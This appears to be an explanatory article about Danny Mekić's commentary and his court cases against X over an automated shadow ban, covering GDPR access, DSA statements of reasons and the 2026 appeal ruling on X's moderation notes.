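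His own solution was to keep the fastest models off the road in cities. The five largest Dutch cities have since moved partly in that direction and want fast electric vehicles off the bike lanes, according to Leiden University's *Can fatbikes and e-bikes be banned from bike lanes in Dutch cities?* (2025). It is doubtful whether they have the authority to ban them. Geerten Boogaard, a professor of constitutional law at Leiden, thinks a total ban isn't the solution.

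### Debts, ballots and sirens

The day after the NRC piece, Trouw published Mekić's article on "buy now, pay later" services such as Klarna and Riverty. Dutch customers place tens of millions of orders a year through them, and some end up in debt. Mekić objected to fighting those debts with further intrusions into people's privacy. This is a harder case for him than the supermarket. To avoid lending to people who can't repay, a lender has to know something about their finances, and a cashier can't replace that knowledge. The alternative is to restrict the service for everyone, including people who always pay on time.

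Mekić, who works as an innovation expert, published his earliest newspaper piece in Trouw on 13 March 2023. He granted that voting online would be easy, but found the disadvantages too great and told readers to choose safe voting, "so not online". A year later he defended the civil defence sirens, which date from shortly after the Second World War and which the Dutch government wanted to abolish, at a saving of €0.75 per resident. He thought it short-sighted to give them up while people in Ukraine and Israel were hearing theirs every day.

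### Television and artificial intelligence

Mekić now reaches most of his audience through broadcasting. According to his website, NRC called him the most popular business expert on Dutch television, but the site gives no date.

Mekić appears regularly on the consumer programme *Kassa*. In one broadcast he discussed Ticketmaster, whose parent company an American jury had just found to be a monopoly, while the Dutch competition authority had seen no reason to investigate. He also discussed the millions of cars that would fail their inspection because of the shutdown of the old 2G mobile network. In both cases, he argued, regulators had acted late or not at all and lawmakers had barely thought ten years ahead. In another broadcast he welcomed Wero, the European successor to the Dutch payment system iDEAL, because it will better protect customers who order from abroad. He warned that criminals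 were already preparing to impersonate Wero, which almost nobody knew yet.

In a lighter appearance, on RTL Nieuws, he explained why a penguin that walks away from its colony in a Werner Herzog documentary had become popular online. In 2025 he commented on Instagram blocking searches for terms related to the Democrats. Leiden put "accidentally" in quotation marks in its headline about this, which suggests that someone, though not necessarily Mekić, doubted the block was accidental.

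Mekić's second January column contains an earlier version of the warning in his keynote blurb that reliance on AI erodes human skill. He wrote that children need reading, writing and arithmetic to acquire digital skills, and that digital skills can't replace them. People with low literacy also live shorter and less healthy lives on average, and have poorer financial prospects. He wanted schools to spend more time on the basics.

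The warning about AI is plausible for people, who lose most skills they stop practising. Whether AI also gets worse depends on how companies train their models. If they use whatever people happen to write, worse writing will produce worse models, but they can also select better material or pay experts to produce it. Mekić promises on his website to show audiences how to break the cycle, so he doesn't regard the decline as inevitable.

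## The court cases against X

On 11 October 2023 Mekić posted a link on X to an article by NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster, about the proposed CSAM regulation. His post repeated the headline, which contained the word *kinderporno* (child pornography), and quoted a critic who objected to scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people to catch a relatively small number of criminals. X's automated system flagged the post as a possible breach of the platform's rules against child abuse, and his account and posts disappeared from search. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other users couldn't find him.

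People call such a hidden restriction a shadow ban. The best source for what happened is the first judgment in the dispute, from the Amsterdam District Court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). On 13 October Mekić asked X for all the data it was processing about him in connection with the "search ban". Two days later he added a longer list of requests, including internal notes, blacklists and the logic behind any automated decisions. On 16 October X reviewed the post, decided that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. On 14 November X answered his request by pointing to parts of its privacy policy, and three days later he went to court. X did not tell him which post had set off the filter until January 2024.

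X restricted Mekić's account on 11 October after its filter reacted to a word in a news headline, but some reports of the case name the wrong post as the cause. Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* attributes the ban to his Volkskrant article, and Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, attributes it to a post accusing the Commission of spreading misleading information. The Volkskrant article only came out on 13 October. The mistake is easy to make because Mekić was already asking X about the ban that day, but it makes X look as if it were punishing a critic. X told Mekić that no third party had alerted it. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) incorrectly reports that X suspended him, when he could still use the rest of the service.

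### Access to his data

Mekić brought two cases against X and represented himself in both. He won most of what he asked for in rulings issued on two consecutive days in July 2024. The 4 July ruling concerned his right of access under Article 15 GDPR.

X argued that it had already answered Mekić, pointing to its privacy policy and to the "X Data Archive", which holds a user's posts, likes and account details. The court disagreed, because Mekić wanted to know what X had done with his data. It said the privacy policy describes how X might process people's data, and the archive mostly covers what the user has done on X.

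X also objected that Mekić, a journalist and PhD researcher, might want to write about its systems. The court answered that nobody has to give a reason for an access request, and that a second motive doesn't make a request abusive. Finally, X said it feared he would publish its trade secrets, but it had hardly explained which data contained a secret or why. The court added that Mekić had never asked for the algorithm itself and had no right to it under Article 15.

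Part of the judgment is about automated decisions. The GDPR gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal consequences for them or significantly affects them. X said that its decision wasn't automated, because people had set the system's parameters. On that interpretation, hardly any decision would count as automated, since people set up nearly every system. The court asked instead whether a person had taken part in this particular decision, which would require somebody with the authority to change it to review it using all the relevant information.

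It is less clear whether the restriction affected Mekić significantly, since it lasted five days and concerned search. The court reasoned that he uses his account to present himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work. It added that X might have reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation against child abuse, which could have led to a criminal complaint and kept him out of the United States. This second reason is weak, because in the same judgment the court rejected his request for data about such a report. X denied having made one, and his only evidence that reports were automatic was a post by Elon Musk. The first reason is good enough for a speaker and commentator, but somebody who posts for a few friends would struggle to rely on it.

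The court accepted that X may restrict an account while it investigates a post. But it found that X should have told Mekić about the restriction and the possible consequences at the time, which would have let him object. Once he asked, X should also have told him which factors had counted in the decision, in enough detail for him to understand and challenge it.

The court gave X one month to give Mekić a full copy of his data, with enough context to check it, and to identify the parties it had shared the data with. X also had to provide his "reputation scores" and labels, whose existence it had denied. Mekić had shown the court images of labels on accounts. X also had to hand over the Guano notes, the chronological record of actions taken on an account in Guano, its internal moderation system.

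The court refused to order access to blacklists, because Mekić and the journalists he cited only suspected that X kept them. It also refused his request for a message that a human rights organisation had supposedly sent X about him. For the requests it granted, the court set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay, because X had shown too little sign of taking its GDPR duties seriously.

### The small claim

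The court issued its 5 July ruling under the European small claims procedure, which handles claims of up to €5,000. Mekić claimed $1.87, the share of his X Premium subscription for the days when X had hidden him. X objected that the case was worth far more than €5,000 because the outcome could affect other cases. The court counted only Mekić's own interest. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta point out in *Shadowbanned on X* (2024) that otherwise nobody could use the procedure against a large company, since the value of a precedent would always push the claim over the limit.

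X argued that search visibility wasn't an essential part of the service and that its terms let it limit visibility anyway. Mekić hadn't argued that those terms were unfair, but Dutch judges can examine consumer terms on their own initiative. The judge found the clause unfair because it allowed X to suspend a paid service at any time, for any reason and without notice, and awarded him the $1.87. According to Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, the court also observed that Mekić's followers, about 20,000, were a tiny part of X's roughly 64 million users. To reach anyone else, he depended on people being able to find him.

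This is in slight tension with the previous day's ruling, in which the same court accepted that X could restrict him while it investigated. The two are compatible if X may restrict a paying customer while it investigates but owes the customer money when the post turns out to be harmless.

Mekić also relied on Article 17 of the DSA, which requires a platform that restricts the visibility of a user's content to send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. X argued that this covered individual posts and not a whole account, which would have meant that the broader restriction needed less explanation. The court rejected the argument. X then pointed to three messages it had sent him, but the court found that they didn't properly explain the restriction, the facts and rules behind it or the ways to challenge it.

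X's more serious objection was that explaining every decision is disproportionate at its scale. Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has raised the same concern. He grants that the duty can be very expensive and that explanations may help spammers and criminals get around moderation. But Article 17 has no general proportionality test and only narrow exceptions, chiefly for deceptive commercial content and orders from the authorities. The court added that the DSA places its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, so X's size counted against it. The objection is therefore a poor defence under the law, though it is a reasonable criticism of it. Even that criticism isn't strong in a case like this one, because a system that can hide an account automatically can also send a notice automatically, even if a good explanation takes more work.

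Article 12 of the DSA requires a contact point through which users can reach the platform quickly and efficiently. X's help centre had replied to Mekić within two days, but with an unhelpful standard message. The court ordered X to give him a proper contact point or pay a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000. It refused his request to make X fix the problem for everybody because that went beyond his own interest.

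Commentators disagree about whether the court formally declared a breach of Article 17. Golunova writes that it declared breaches of both articles. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta write that the court found in its reasoning that X had fallen short of Article 17, but did not declare a breach because Mekić had by then learned the reasons for the restriction. Their version is somewhat more convincing because they cite the judgment paragraph by paragraph. The difference is minor, since in both accounts the court found X's explanations inadequate.

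Van de Kerkhof and Goanta also noticed that X, in its defence, more or less admitted that its entries in a public EU database were incomplete. Platforms must send their moderation decisions to this database, and X had been sending only decisions that involved no automation. Yet it told the court that an automated system had restricted Mekić by mistake.

The ruling won't help everyone who suspects a shadow ban. Anyone can check whether an account has vanished from search by typing in its name, but Leerssen expects users to have trouble proving, without help from regulators, that a platform has moved their posts down other people's feeds.

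### The offer of secrecy

Mekić had the GDPR judgment served on X on 14 August 2024. X offered him some of the data that day and again on 22 August, on condition that he sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, but he refused.

X's offer made some sense if the company really feared that its notes would help people evade moderation, because confidentiality would have let Mekić check his data without teaching anyone else how the system worked. But the court had ordered X to hand over the data, not to negotiate about it. An agreement could also have stopped Mekić from discussing what X had recorded about him, a serious restriction for a newspaper commentator.

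X then asked the district court to lift or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done everything it could. Dutch law allows this when somebody can't comply with an order. On 26 March 2025 the court refused, because X was able to comply and had chosen to provide only limited information. It also rejected Mekić's request to raise the penalties, because he had told X that he wouldn't collect them for the time being. The penalties would have reached about €770,000 by the date of the ruling if they had run without interruption since mid-September 2024, a month after he served the judgment.

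Leiden University reported that X feared setting a precedent. Mekić similarly explained that "Twitter doesn't want to be transparent to all those other millions of users". If he could see his Guano notes, other users could ask for theirs.

Mekić had meanwhile asked the Dutch DSA supervisor, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), to act against X. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta had suggested that a complaint to the national supervisor might suit such disputes better than a small claim, since a supervisor can order changes for all users. The ACM turned down his request on 18 March 2025, partly because a civil case was already under way, according to two members of parliament who later asked the government about it. A regulator with limited staff has to choose its cases, but the lawsuit was a poor substitute for ACM action because the district court had already declined to make X improve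 its contact point for anyone except Mekić.

Also in 2025, he received the Felipe Rodriquez Award from the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom.

### The Guano notes on appeal

X had also appealed against the GDPR ruling itself. It gave Mekić the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and by April 2026 he had received only about 10 percent of the data X held on him, according to MLex.

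At a hearing on 22 September 2025, X told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that the notes could reveal how its moderation, spam filters and advertising settings worked. It said somebody could compare them with a user's posts and work out which words had triggered the system. X argued that this was a risk even if Mekić himself was harmless, because if he won, spammers and other abusers could request the notes on their own accounts and learn from them.

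Three University of Amsterdam scholars, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, answered these arguments in an expert opinion, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (2025). They worked without pay and declared no interest in the outcome, though Leerssen had earlier called Mekić a "trailblazer". They hadn't seen the blacked-out passages.

They first disputed that the notes were trade secrets. By law, a trade secret must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. They argued that a competitor would gain nothing from a log about one user, and that the date and time of an action are too ordinary to qualify. The DSA also requires X to disclose much of the same information in its terms, its register of adverts and its statements of reasons to users.

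On evasion, they replied that the notes record what the system did, not how it reached its decision. Anyone could guess that X watches for the word "kinderporno". Because modern moderation combines many techniques that change constantly, an abuser would need a lot of fresh data to reconstruct the system. Abusers can often see for themselves that X has removed a post, and many wouldn't want to identify themselves to X to request their notes. If one did, X could still refuse part of the request because of that person's record.

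They used X's own figures to argue that it could seldom justify secrecy by the need to prevent crime. From October 2024 to March 2025, X took 1,506 measures in the Netherlands over suspected breaches of the law and 4,532,028 over breaches of its own rules. But about 97 percent of the measures under its own rules concerned spam and platform manipulation, which gives some support to X's worry about precedent. People who spam or manipulate the platform have a commercial reason to study the filters and can do so with thousands of accounts at once, so the worry is more realistic for them than for almost anyone else.

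The Court of Appeal decided to read the unredacted notes itself. In its ruling of 14 April 2026 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2026:961), it went through the notes section by section and ruled against X on most sections (ICTRecht, *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026).

| What X had hidden | Result | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation labels, such as "not suitable for work" | X must show them | X couldn't explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
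| Advertising labels | X must show them | They gave only a level of reliability and left the workings of the system hidden |
| Spam filter labels | X must show them | There were few, some were out of date, and X hadn't made a concrete risk plausible |
| Account security data | X must show them | They added little to what Mekić already knew |
| Technical data | X must show them | X offered only generalities |
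| Names of employees | X may hide them | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić had said he didn't need them |
| Exact times of automated actions | X may hide them but must give the day | They could show how fast the systems respond, which bots could exploit |

The exact times are the only point on which X persuaded the court that disclosure could help abusers. Someone who knows how many seconds a filter takes to react can build a bot that acts faster. The scholars had seen no obstacle to releasing the notes in full, but their point that a time isn't a trade secret doesn't address this risk. Mekić loses little without the exact times, because he can follow what X did to his account from the dates.

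X failed on everything else for lack of detail. It had described dangers that might arise if many people saw many notes, but the court wanted to know what harm would follow from showing these labels to this user. That test is hard for a platform to meet, since a single label rarely does damage by itself. X might still win against a spammer who asked for current filter labels, because it could point to a specific person and a specific use.

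MLex summarised the result as full access. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* calls the access "extensive", which is more accurate given the two exceptions.

### Questions in parliament

Three days after the ruling, MPs Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) and Dassen (Volt) put seventeen questions to the government. They called the judgment historic and asked whether every user could now see nearly everything X held on them. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied on 3 June in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026) that the court had applied Article 15 to the facts of one case without reinterpreting it. But she concluded from the ruling that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

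Her reading is sound. The GDPR already required courts to weigh access against trade secrets and ruled out withholding everything. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice had confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about credit scores, that a judge may need to see the disputed data to weigh the two. The Amsterdam court was unusually thorough in doing this. Other users can borrow its reasoning, but each will have to argue from their own notes.

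The members of parliament also asked about reports that X had repeatedly tried to impose a gag on Mekić. Van Bruggen said she knew of this only from the media and couldn't establish what had happened. The new European rules against lawsuits meant to silence people wouldn't ordinarily protect him, since he was the one who had sued, but they might apply if X brought a claim in response.

She agreed that everyone should be able to use the right of access, whatever their legal knowledge or means, and referred to the guidance on the Data Protection Authority's website. This was a weak answer, because Mekić, who has legal training and argued the case himself, still needed almost two and a half years to get a ruling on a five-day restriction. Irion and colleagues had made a similar complaint at the end of their 27-page opinion on a right that people are supposed to be able to exercise easily.

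The ruling took effect at once, but the government has no role in enforcing it. If X doesn't comply, Mekić has to act himself, for example by collecting the penalties he had earlier left uncollected. X had three months to appeal to the Supreme Court. There is no public sign that X appealed or that it has given him the rest of the notes.
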